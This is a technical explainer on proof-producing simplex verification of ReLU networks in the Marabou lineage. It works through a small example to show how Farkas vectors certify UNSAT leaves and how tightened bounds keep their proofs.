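# Proof-producing simplex verification of ReLU networks

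## Why does a "no counterexample" answer need a proof?

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a statement about a trained network's behaviour holds for every input in some region. The region nearly always contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot show that the statement holds for all of them. The verifier can either find a counterexample, meaning an input in the region for which the statement fails, or report that none exists. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches one of these two answers.

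"No counterexample" is usually the answer people hope for, but by itself it gives them nothing to check. A proof-producing verifier therefore records, as it searches, why the search finds no counterexample. A separate, much simpler program, called the proof checker, then goes through the record.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described the ancestor of the verifiers that this report covers. The solver extended simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks with ReLU activations. Katz and colleagues wanted to check a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small neural networks replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex and has since grown into a general tool. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its second major version. Isac, Barrett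 and colleagues (2022) added proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. As far as they knew, no other verifier could then support a "no counterexample" answer with a proof.

### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers, and numbers travel through the layers in one direction. Each neuron after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant. In the hidden layers the result then passes through an activation function, here the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

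ReLU(b) = b if b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

We write b for a ReLU's input and f for its output. A ReLU has two linear pieces, called *phases*. In the active phase, b ≥ 0 and f = b. In the inactive phase, b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

A *property* is the statement that the user wants to establish. For example, one ACAS Xu property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The verifier is given the negation of the property as a *query*, a set of constraints requiring that the input lies in the specified region, every neuron computes its proper value, and the output violates the property. If some assignment of numbers to the variables satisfies all the constraints, the query is SAT and the property fails. Otherwise, the query is UNSAT and the property holds.

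The running example is a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden neurons one after the other, and one output:

```
b1 = x1 − x2
f1 = ReLU(b1)
b2 = −2·f1
f2 = ReLU(b2)
y  = f2
```

The desired property is that the output never falls between 0.25 and 0.5 when x1 is in [2, 3] and x2 is in [−1, 1]. The query therefore asks for an input in that box whose output does fall there. Its bounds are:

| Variable | Lower bound | Upper bound |
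|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |
| b1 | −5 | 5 |
| f1 | 0 | 5 |
| b2 | −10 | 10 |
| f2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The network comes from Isac and colleagues, but some of the bounds differ. Their version has b1 ≤ 0.5, which contradicts b1 = x1 − x2 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1, so the linear constraints have no solution even without the ReLUs. The table's bounds on b1, f1 and b2 are loose enough to allow every value the network can compute from these inputs.

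A person can show in one line that this query is UNSAT. Since f1 is never negative, b2 is never positive, so f2 and y are 0 for every input, and 0 is not in [0.25, 0.5]. A solver reaches the same answer through more mechanical steps, and the proof records those steps.

### From a network to A·V = 0

The solver keeps the linear constraints separate from the ReLU constraints. It writes the linear equations as A·V = 0, where the matrix A (the *tableau*) contains the coefficients and the column vector V contains the variables, and it keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A nonzero constant in an equation can be represented by an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds both equal that constant.

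Marabou's preprocessor then makes an addition that matters a good deal for proofs. For each ReLU it introduces an *auxiliary variable* a = f − b with the bound a ≥ 0, which is always true because ReLU(b) is never smaller than b. The running example now has five rows:

```
row 1:   x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
row 2:   −2·f1 − b2   = 0
row 3:   f2 − y       = 0
row 4:   f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
row 5:   f2 − b2 − a2 = 0
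```

Both a1 and a2 have lower bound 0, and the bounds on f and b give them upper bounds of 10 and 10.5.

With the variable a, bounds can express each phase. The active phase becomes b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, which forces a to be 0 and f to equal b. The inactive phase becomes b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0. In the 2022 version of the proofs, the active phase instead added the equation f = b as a new row, so the tableau grew as the search went deeper. Adding a row is slow because the solver must recompute the tableau from scratch. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding new rows cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. It also meant the solver no longer had to save whole tableaus for backtracking.

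### How simplex searches

Simplex is best known as an optimisation method, but a verifier needs only its first phase, which decides whether any V satisfies the equations and bounds.

Simplex picks one variable per row to be *basic* and writes it as a combination of the remaining, *non-basic* variables. It also assigns every variable a value. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, and the algorithm removes the violations one by one. If a non-basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver moves it inside and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. The solver can't change a basic variable directly, because its row determines its value. It must find a non-basic variable in that row that can move in the direction that reduces the violation, and swap the roles of the two. This swap is called a *pivot*. The variable that violated its bounds is then non-basic,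 so the solver can move it.

If a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its row can move within its own bounds to bring it closer, the constraints have no solution. If every variable is within its bounds, the solver has found a solution. Pivots only rescale rows and add them to each other, so the set of solutions never changes. Every row that simplex reaches is therefore a weighted sum of the rows it started with, and the proofs depend on this.

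In the running example, let b1, b2, y, a1 and a2 be basic:

```
b1 = x1 − x2
b2 = −2·f1
y  = f2
a1 = f1 − x1 + x2
a2 = f2 + 2·f1
```

Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies the equations but leaves x1, f2 and y too low. Raising x1 to 2 makes b1 = 2 and a1 = −2. Raising f2 to 0.25 makes y = 0.25 and a2 = 0.25. Now only a1 is out of bounds. Its row contains f1, which has room to grow, so the solver pivots a1 with f1 and gets f1 = a1 + x1 − x2. It raises a1 to 0, which gives f1 = 2, b2 = −4 and a2 = 4.25. The result is

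x1 = 2, x2 = 0, b1 = 2, f1 = 2, b2 = −4, f2 = 0.25, y = 0.25, a1 = 0, a2 = 4.25.

All five equations hold and every variable is within its bounds, so the linear part of the query has a solution. This solution is not a counterexample, though, because the network can never produce these values. The first neuron satisfies its ReLU constraint, since ReLU(2) = 2, but the second does not, since ReLU(−4) = 0 and f2 = 0.25. Some other solutions of the linear part violate both constraints, such as x1 = 2, x2 = 1, b1 = 1, f1 = 2, b2 = −4, f2 = y = 0.25 with a1 = 1 and a2 = 4.25.

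### Repairing and splitting ReLUs

Trying every combination of phases for n ReLUs means solving up to 2ⁿ linear problems, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Reluplex instead allows a ReLU to be broken temporarily, just as simplex allows a violated bound, and repairs it by changing b or f to match the other, with a pivot where necessary. Only after five repair steps on the same ReLU did Katz and colleagues use a *case split*, which replaces the query with two subqueries, one for each phase.

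No repair works in the running example. Lowering f2 to 0 violates its lower bound of 0.25, and raising b2 to 0.25 would need a negative f1. So the solver has to split on the second ReLU. In the inactive subquery, f2 ≤ 0, which contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25. In the active subquery, a2 ≤ 0, but a2 = f2 + 2·f1 is at least 0.25. Both subqueries are contradictory, so the answer is UNSAT.

Splitting on the first ReLU instead would have taken more work. Its inactive subquery has no solution, since b1 ≤ 0 immediately contradicts b1 ≥ 1. But its active subquery still allows the assignment simplex found above, so the solver would have to split on the second ReLU anyway. Choosing a good ReLU to split on is a large part of designing these solvers, and the length of the proof also depends on it.

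The general loop, which Isac and colleagues set out in their conference slides, runs as follows:

1. Look for an assignment that satisfies the linear part.
2. If there is none, this subquery is UNSAT.
3. If there is one, test it against the ReLUs. If they all hold, the query is SAT and the assignment contains a counterexample.
4. If some ReLU is broken, split into two subqueries and repeat with each.

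The splits form a tree, and the original query is UNSAT exactly when every leaf is. Solvers shorten the tree by deducing tighter bounds as they go. Here, row 1 gives b1 ≥ 1, which fixes the first ReLU as active without any split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to eliminate the rest. Marabou still uses a tree of case splits, but by default it now replaces the Reluplex repair steps with DeepSoI, which tries to minimise the total violation of the ReLUs instead of repairing them individually.

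### What a user can check

If the answer is SAT, the user can run the network on the input values from the assignment and check the output. It then doesn't matter how the verifier searched or whether it has bugs.

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, relies on such replays to score its participants because its organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If the violation is real, each tool that reported "holds" loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. They therefore scored the regular track twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples.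 The tolerant scoring accepted more counterexamples, which made a further 433 "holds" answers from five tools incorrect, 382 of them from SobolBox.

I would not read much into that number as an error rate, because the margin is so thin. It matters more that the organisers knew a "holds" answer was wrong only because another tool had produced a counterexample. If no tool finds one, a wrong "holds" earns full marks. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring proofs of UNSAT from participants as a longer-term goal.

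Outside a competition, a user who doubts an UNSAT answer can run a second verifier, but two verifiers can agree and both be wrong. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples, hidden well enough that the usual attacks miss them, and ran several verifiers on them. Any "verified" answer on such an instance is false. On one network with an average-pooling layer, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the strongest verifiers, both "verified" all nine planted instances when they split on activations. The fault was in a library that both use, which wrongly treated two settings of the pooling layer as equal without giving a warning. Comparing the two tools would therefore not have revealed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou also gave false answers, on networks with tanh activations and on vision transformers. Its developers suspect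 the interaction with an external optimiser, but the exact cause remains unknown. No verifier gave a false "verified" on the fully connected ReLU networks, or on the convolutional ones without pooling or other activations.

Rounding can also make a verifier's answer wrong, even if its code has no ordinary bugs. A Reluplex run on a large network can take millions of pivots, each with multiplications and divisions. Exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower, so the solver uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded after every operation. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness", and listed externally checkable proofs among the possible remedies. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*,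 showed that an adversary can exploit rounding. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, only just declared the network robust around it, then searched nearby for an image that the network, as actually run on a computer, classifies differently. They found such pairs for both handwritten digits and colour photographs. Their attack exploits rounding in both the running network and the verifier, and a proof about exact arithmetic can help only with rounding in the verifier.

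*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proving the verifier itself correct as commonly intractable, since verifiers are complex programs that their developers have tuned for speed. A proof checker is small by comparison. If each UNSAT answer comes with a proof, only the checker needs to be correct, because a bug in the solver either leaves the proof valid or makes the check fail. Testing with planted counterexamples can expose a bug in any verifier, but it gives no assurance that a particular answer is correct.

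### Why not every proof can be short

There is strong reason to think that some UNSAT answers have no proof about as compact as a counterexample, although it would be ideal if they all did.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate whose length and checking time are polynomial in the size of the problem. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU query is SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. To show hardness, they translated Boolean formulas into networks. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can express "q1 or q2 or q3". The query uses one such unit for each clause of the formula and requires their outputs to sum to the number of clauses, so it is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

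In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired two gaps in the original argument. One concerned inputs that are real numbers other than 0 and 1. The other, more relevant to proofs, was that Katz and colleagues had proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate without ruling out that its numbers might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the choice of phases as the certificate. Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program has a solution, it has one of polynomial size, so whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too.

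For an UNSAT answer, showing that one choice of phases fails is not enough, because all the other choices must fail too. If every UNSAT query had a polynomial-size proof that a checker could verify in polynomial time, then so would the "no" answers of every problem in NP, because the verification problem is NP-complete. NP would then equal coNP. Isac and colleagues point out that whether the two classes are equal is a major open problem. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ, so a proof format should not rely on their being equal.

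This argument concerns the worst case, and many individual queries can still have short proofs. The running example needs only one split. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. For an ACAS Xu network, the maximum is 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. When Katz and colleagues proved one property on 41 of these networks, their solver made about 1.5 million splits, or some 37,000 per network. That is a tiny fraction of the maximum, but it still leaves a proof with a great many leaves to cover. The proof for each leaf is short. The leaf's linear constraints contradict each other under the bounds that the splits have set, and a single list of numbers, one per row of the tableau, is enough to prove the contradiction.

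## How does one vector prove that linear constraints have no solution?

At each leaf, the solver has reached a contradiction from linear constraints alone: the equations A·V = 0 and the bounds l ≤ V ≤ u. Suppose that a split has made the first ReLU of the running example inactive, so that b1 ≤ 0. Multiplying row 1 by −1 gives

−x1 + x2 + b1 = 0.

Since x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≤ 1 and b1 ≤ 0, the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it can never be 0 and this subquery is UNSAT. The whole proof is the vector (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which means multiplying row 1 by −1 and ignoring the other rows. Anyone with the query can repeat the calculation.

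### The Farkas variant

In general, the proof is a Farkas vector w with one multiplier for each of the m rows. Multiplying the rows by these numbers and adding them up gives a single equation. If c_j is the coefficient that x_j ends up with, the equation is

wᵀ·A·V = c_1·x_1 + … + c_n·x_n = 0.

The bounds limit how large the left side can be. A variable with a positive coefficient contributes most at its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient contributes most at its lower bound. The largest possible value is therefore

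```
U(w) =   sum of c_j·u(x_j) over all j with c_j > 0
       + sum of c_j·l(x_j) over all j with c_j < 0
```

Isac and colleagues adapted Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, to this setting. If every variable's lower bound is at most its upper bound, the constraints have no solution exactly when U(w) is negative for some vector w.

One direction takes two lines to prove. Suppose U(w) < 0 and some V satisfies all the constraints:

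- A·V = 0, so wᵀ·A·V = 0.
- l ≤ V ≤ u, so wᵀ·A·V ≤ U(w) < 0, which is a contradiction.

A user who wants to trust an UNSAT leaf needs only this direction, wherever w came from.

The converse, that such a vector exists whenever the constraints have no solution, is harder to prove. It matters to whoever builds the solver, because without it some UNSAT leaves might have no vector. If no V within the bounds satisfies the equations, then for each V within the bounds, choosing w = −A·V makes wᵀ·A·V negative, because the product is minus a sum of squares that are not all zero. But this w changes with V, and the proof needs a single w that works for every V within the bounds. Linear-programming duality guarantees that such a w exists.

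Geometrically, as V ranges over everything the bounds allow, A·V fills a flat-sided convex region in m-dimensional space. The constraints have no solution exactly when this region does not contain the origin. A plane then separates the region from the origin, and w is perpendicular to that plane. In *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024) proved the textbook Farkas lemma and the duality theorem in the proof assistant Lean, so a computer has checked both. Isac and colleagues instead used the fact that simplex always reaches an answer with a suitable choice of pivots, and showed how to turn each of its UNSAT answers into a vector.

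The lemma is stated for finite bounds only. If x_j has no upper bound, a positive c_j makes U(w) infinite and the vector proves nothing, so a useful w must make c_j zero or negative. If x_j has no lower bound, c_j must be zero or positive, and if x_j has neither bound, c_j must be zero. With these restrictions, and with zero times infinity counted as zero, the lemma still holds. Dvorak and Kolmogorov proved a version of Farkas' lemma that allows infinite values under four preconditions, each of which excludes some pattern of infinite entries in the matrix. A network's weights are finite, so infinite bounds alone violate none of these preconditions.

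### The two ways simplex can fail

The simplex procedure that Isac and colleagues extend has exactly two rules that end in UNSAT.

When a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound, the proof stores only the variable's name instead of a vector. In the running example, this happens to f2 when a split makes the second ReLU inactive, since f2 ≤ 0 contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25. A vector would also have worked in this leaf, because row 3 gives f2 − y ≤ 0 − 0.25, but sometimes no vector exists. An example is the single equation p − q = 0 with the impossible bounds 1 ≤ p ≤ 0 and with q between −10 and 10. The multiplier 1 gives a largest value of 0 + 10 = 10, and the multiplier −1 gives −1 + 10 = 9. Both values are positive, and rescaling never changes the sign, so no multiplier proves a contradiction. This is why the lemma has to assume l ≤ u and the proof format needs a separate marker for this case.

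The other rule applies when a basic variable is out of bounds and nothing in its row can move to help. Let the row be x_i = Σ c_j·x_j, where the x_j are the non-basic variables. Isac and colleagues define two *slack sets*:

- slack⁺(x_i) contains the non-basic variables that could still push x_i up. These are the ones with c_j > 0 that are below their upper bound and the ones with c_j < 0 that are above their lower bound.
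- slack⁻(x_i) contains those that could still push x_i down. These are the ones with c_j > 0 that are above their lower bound and the ones with c_j < 0 that are below their upper bound.

Simplex returns UNSAT if x_i is below its lower bound and slack⁺(x_i) is empty, or if x_i is above its upper bound and slack⁻(x_i) is empty.

This also reduces to a pair of contradictory bounds. Suppose x_i is below its lower bound l(x_i) and slack⁺(x_i) is empty. Then every variable on the right side of the row with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound, and every one with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound, so the right side is as large as it can be. The right side equals the current value of x_i, so the row implies an upper bound for x_i that is smaller than l(x_i). If a non-basic variable lies beyond its bound, the largest permitted value of the right side is even smaller, so the conclusion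 still holds. The case where x_i is too high is symmetric.

Moving x_i to the other side of the row gives

Σ c_j·x_j − x_i = 0,

whose left side has a negative maximum. This is just the kind of equation that a Farkas vector has to produce. When x_i is too high, the same row with all its signs reversed does the job. Only one thing is still missing, which is how the failing row was put together from the rows of the original query.

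### Reading the multipliers off a row

The tableau can hold the information that the solver would otherwise need to keep in a log of its pivots. Before the search starts, the solver adds a fresh variable to each row. These variables, s_1 to s_m, each appear in only one row and have lower and upper bounds of 0, so they don't change the solutions. The starting matrix then has the form [C | I], where C contains the original coefficients and I is an identity matrix.

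A pivot only rescales rows and adds them to each other, so it multiplies the tableau from the left by a matrix. The tableau starts as [C | I], so after any number of pivots it is [E·C | E], where E is the product of these matrices. The last m entries of any row are therefore the multipliers that build that row from the original ones, and the solver only has to copy them out.

The leaf where both ReLUs are active shows this at work. In the 2022 format, each active phase adds an equation f = b, so Isac and colleagues have these five rows:

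```
row 1:   x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
row 2:   −b2 − 2·f1   = 0
row 3:   f2 − y       = 0
row 4:   b1 − f1      = 0
row 5:   b2 − f2      = 0
```

Simplex reaches the assignment x1 = 2, x2 = 1, b1 = f1 = 1 and b2 = f2 = y = −2. The basic variable b2 has the row b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2. The split requires b2 ≥ 0, so b2 must increase. That would take a smaller x1 or a larger x2, but x1 is already at its lower bound and x2 at its upper bound. The set slack⁺(b2) is therefore empty, and simplex returns UNSAT.

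With the fresh variables written out, the failing row comes about as follows. Adding row 1 to row 4 gives

x1 − x2 − f1 + s1 + s4 = 0,

and adding −2 times this to row 2 gives

−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·s1 + s2 − 2·s4 = 0.

The coefficients of s1 to s5 are −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, so w = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

### Checking the vector

To check w, a user goes back to the original five rows:

```
−2 · (x1 − x2 − b1)  =  −2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·b1
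 1 · (−b2 − 2·f1)    =  −b2 − 2·f1
 0 · (f2 − y)        =  0
−2 · (b1 − f1)       =  −2·b1 + 2·f1
 0 · (b2 − f2)       =  0
                        ------------------------
sum                  =  −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2
```

Both b1 and f1 cancel. The coefficients of x1 and b2 are negative, so their lower bounds count, and the coefficient of x2 is positive, so its upper bound counts:

U(w) = −2·2 + 2·1 − 1·0 = −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

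Since −2 is negative, this leaf has no solution.

The check uses only w and the original rows, not the row stored when simplex stopped, so it is fairly tolerant of rounding. If rounding errors changed the first multiplier to −2.001, for example, b1 would no longer cancel, and the sum would be −2.001·x1 + 2.001·x2 + 0.001·b1 − b2. With b1 ≤ 5, its largest value is −4.002 + 2.001 + 0.005 − 0 = −1.996, which is still negative, so the vector is still a valid proof. If b1 had no upper bound, the 0.001·b1 term would leave the sum with no upper bound, and the vector would no longer be a valid proof. This is a practical reason to want finite bounds on every variable.

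With the auxiliary variables of newer Marabou versions, row 4 is f1 − b1 − a1 = 0. The signs of b1 and f1 are reversed, so the row's multiplier becomes +2. The vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·a1, which is again at most −2. The only bound this uses on a1 is a1 ≥ 0, which holds in both phases of the first ReLU. The contradiction therefore does not depend on the first ReLU being active, a fact that is not visible in the 2022 rows.

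### Why the bounds need no multipliers

A certificate that a system of inequalities has no solution is a list of nonnegative multipliers, one for each inequality. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels all the variables and leaves a false statement about numbers. The textbook lemma treats bounds like any other inequality, so each bound has a multiplier too. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses the lemma in this form.

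Applied to a Marabou leaf, such a certificate would contain w plus two more numbers per variable: p_j for the inequality u(x_j) − x_j ≥ 0, and q_j for x_j − l(x_j) ≥ 0. For the leaf above, the full combination is

(−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2) + 2·(x1 − 2) + 2·(1 − x2) + 1·(b2 − 0) = −2.

The first bracket is 0 in any solution and the others are at least 0, so the total can't be −2.

The extra numbers add no information, however, because w determines the best multipliers for the bounds. For x_j to cancel, p_j − q_j must equal c_j. If c_j is positive, the simplest choice is p_j = c_j and q_j = 0, and if it is negative, p_j = 0 and q_j = −c_j. Any other choice adds the same positive amount t to both. This changes the total by t·(u(x_j) − l(x_j)), which is never negative, so it cannot strengthen the proof. With the simplest choice for every x_j, the total is U(w).

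*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) uses this. The theorem behind its checker is about the long form, so the checker rebuilds the bound multipliers from w before applying the theorem. General-purpose optimisers also leave out the bound multipliers. In Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, the *FarkasDual* attribute contains multipliers for the constraints but not for the variable bounds. *Infeasibility certificates*, a documentation page for the optimisation toolkit JuMP, shows how to recover the missing multipliers from the signs of the combined coefficients.

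By a rough count, an ACAS Xu query has 600 rows and 900 variables, so a leaf needs at most 600 numbers. The textbook certificate would need another 1,800 for the bounds.

### How few rows are enough?

Many vectors can prove the same leaf, and some are much shorter than others. In the leaf with both ReLUs active, rows 2 and 5 are enough:

(−b2 − 2·f1) + (b2 − f2) = −2·f1 − f2 ≤ −2·0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

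So (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) is also a proof, and it uses two rows instead of the three that simplex used. No single row is enough, though row 2 comes closest, with a largest value of exactly 0.

The three-row vector uses three rows and three bounds, and if any one of these six constraints is dropped, the other five have a solution. Gurobi calls such a set an *irreducible inconsistent subset* and can compute one for an infeasible model, using a link to Farkas proofs that John Gleeson and Jennifer Ryan described in 1990. *An Incremental Simplex Algorithm with Unsatisfiable Core Generation* (Marić, Spasić and Thiemann, 2025) presents a simplex procedure that extracts sets of this kind and was proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. A failing simplex row always gives an irreducible set. The non-basic variables can move independently of each other, so removing any one bound in the row lets the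 basic variable return to its own bounds. Removing an original row has the same effect because it frees that row's fresh variable. An irreducible set is not necessarily the smallest, as the two-row vector shows.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a newer verifier built on Marabou, gives an example in which the vector uses more rows than it needs. The network has b1 = i1 − i2, b2 = 2·i2 + i3 and output o = f2 − f1. The inputs are between 0 and 1, and the query requires o ≤ −2. For the leaf where the first ReLU is active, the paper's vector combines all five rows to give an upper bound of −1. Three rows are enough, because leaving out both rows that mention b2 and using f2 ≥ 0 directly gives i1 − i2 − f2 + a1 + o ≤ 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 2, which is also −1.

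Vectors with fewer nonzero entries are probably faster to check, since the checker can skip every row whose multiplier is 0. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that removing vectors from proofs did not reduce checking time proportionally. They suspect that the remaining vectors had fewer nonzero entries, but they did not test this.

Gokavarapu proves that an infeasible system of inequalities in d variables always has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of the inequalities, however many there are. If we scale the multipliers to add up to 1, they satisfy d + 1 equations, one for each variable that has to cancel and one for the total. The multipliers that satisfy these equations form a region with corners. The strongest certificate can always be found at a corner, and a corner has at most d + 1 nonzero entries.

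Gokavarapu presents this as a way to compress proofs, and it would compress those of a solver that accumulates extra inequalities. It does not shorten Marabou's vectors, because d counts all the variables in the query and the tableau has fewer rows than variables, so w is already within the limit. The leaf with both ReLUs active has 7 variables, so the limit is 8 constraints, and the two vectors above use 6 and 4.

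No limit smaller than Gokavarapu's holds for all queries. A counterexample is the chain z0 = z1, z1 = z2 and so on up to zm, with z0 ≤ 0, zm ≥ 1 and loose bounds on the variables in between. If we drop any one equation, we can solve the system by setting every variable before the gap to 0 and every variable after it to 1. So every Farkas vector for this chain must use all m equations. With the two bounds at the ends, that makes m + 2 constraints in m + 1 variables, which is exactly Gokavarapu's limit.

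A deep network contains chains like this. If the input bounds contradict the output bounds, the vector needs rows from every layer in between, unless a neuron in one of those layers has a bound tight enough to make some of the rows unnecessary. In the running example, f1 ≥ 0 is such a bound, which is why the two-row proof does not involve the inputs.

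## How does the solver keep a proof of every bound it tightens?

Copying the multipliers from the failing row gives a valid proof only if the row contradicts ground bounds, which come from the query or a case split. But a verifier constantly tightens bounds, and a row often fails only because of a bound the solver derived earlier.

This can happen in the leaf of the running example where both ReLUs are active. Row 1 gives b1 = x1 − x2 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1, and the active phase makes f1 equal to b1, so f1 ≥ 1. Row 2 alone then gives a contradiction, because b2 = −2·f1 ≤ −2 but the split requires b2 ≥ 0. The multipliers (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) select this row. But a proof checker has only the ground bound f1 ≥ 0, which makes the largest value of −b2 − 2·f1 equal to 0. That is not a contradiction, so the proof must also include a derivation of f1 ≥ 1.

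### Interval propagation

Both deductions above are examples of *interval propagation*. Given a row x_i = Σ r_j·x_j, the solver sets each variable on the right to whichever of its bounds makes the sum largest, and the result is an upper bound for x_i. Making the sum as small as possible gives a lower bound:

```
u'(x_i) :=   sum of r_j·u'(x_j) over all j with r_j > 0
           + sum of r_j·l'(x_j) over all j with r_j < 0

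l'(x_i) :=   sum of r_j·l'(x_j) over all j with r_j > 0
           + sum of r_j·u'(x_j) over all j with r_j < 0
```

The solver keeps a new bound only if it is tighter than the current one. Here l' and u' are the current bounds, while l and u are the ground bounds. The two agree until the solver tightens something. Isac and colleagues call the tightened bounds *dynamic*. In the leaf with both ReLUs active, propagation changes three variables:

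| Variable | Ground bounds | Current bounds |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| f1 | 0 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| b2 | 0 to 10 | 0 to −2 |

The right side of the formula uses current bounds, so each tightening can build on earlier ones. For example, the bound on b2 depends on the bound on f1, which depends on the bound on b1.

Storing a proof for each tightening as it happens could take a lot of memory, because a single simplex run can include many thousands of tightenings. An ACAS Xu query in the current format has about 600 rows, so one vector takes 4.8 kB at 8 bytes per number. Katz and colleagues needed about 37,000 splits per network for one property. If each split led to 1,000 tightenings, which is only a guess, the vectors would take up about 180 GB. Isac and colleagues note that many of these tightenings are not used in the final contradiction, so most of that memory could be wasted.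 A solver could delete the unused vectors after closing a leaf, but only if it had also recorded which tightenings depended on which others.

### Simplex proofs before dynamic tightening

Earlier proof-producing simplex solvers largely avoided this problem. Isac and colleagues cite George Necula's 1998 thesis *Compiling with Proofs*, about compilers that attach a safety proof to the code they generate, as earlier work on proofs for several simplex variants. *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, by Dutertre and de Moura (2006), describes the procedure most similar to Marabou's. They designed it for SMT solvers, which decide formulas that mix Boolean logic with theories such as arithmetic. It introduces a variable for every linear expression in the formula, so the matrix stays fixed during the search and only the bounds change. Marabou's auxiliary variables achieve the same for case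 splits.

When a row fails in their solver, the explanation is the set of bounds that block it. For the row b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2 from the previous section, the set would be x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≤ 1 and b2 ≥ 0. *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine) points out that the row's coefficients are the multipliers needed for Farkas' lemma. *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem* (Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann, 2026) uses the same fact to prove the lemma in the proof assistant Isabelle, starting from a formalised simplex algorithm.

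Dutertre and de Moura computed tighter bounds from rows, but only to find which inequalities in the formula were already implied. If the formula contains x ≤ 7 and a row gives x ≤ 5, their solver marks x ≤ 7 as true and can report which inequalities imply it. It does not adopt x ≤ 5 as a new bound, so every bound in an explanation comes from the formula. The bounds useful to a network verifier are computed from the weights and input ranges rather than listed in the formula, and the verifier has to adopt them to make progress.

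### Two vectors per variable

Isac and colleagues' solver stores only two vectors for each variable, however often it tightens the variable's bounds. The vector f_u(x_i) explains the current upper bound, and f_l(x_i) explains the current lower bound. (These vectors are unrelated to f1 and f2, the outputs of the ReLUs.) Each vector has one multiplier per row of the original tableau and explains its bound using only ground bounds, even if the solver used dynamic bounds to find it.

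All the vectors start at zero. When the solver tightens a bound with the row x_i = Σ r_j·x_j, it writes the row as e: Σ r_j·x_j − x_i = 0. Let coef(e) be the multipliers that build e from the original rows. The solver can read them off the columns of the fresh variables, as before. It then replaces one vector:

```
new upper bound:
f_u(x_i) :=   sum of r_j·f_u(x_j) over all j with r_j > 0
            + sum of r_j·f_l(x_j) over all j with r_j < 0
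            + coef(e)

new lower bound:
f_l(x_i) :=   sum of r_j·f_l(x_j) over all j with r_j > 0
            + sum of r_j·f_u(x_j) over all j with r_j < 0
            + coef(e)
```

The rule has the same structure as interval propagation. Wherever the formula for the bound uses u'(x_j), the rule uses the vector that explains u'(x_j), and likewise for l'(x_j). The term coef(e) accounts for the row the solver just used. That row must have the coefficient −1 for x_i, so the solver may first have to rescale it or reverse its signs.

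In the leaf with both ReLUs active, the 2022 format has the rows b1 − f1 = 0 and b2 − f2 = 0 as rows 4 and 5. The vectors for x1 and x2 are zero, because their bounds come from the query. The three tightenings from the start of this section then give these vectors:

```
b1 = x1 − x2   (row 1)      l'(b1) = 2 − 1 = 1
coef(e) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
f_l(b1) = f_l(x1) − f_u(x2) + coef(e) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

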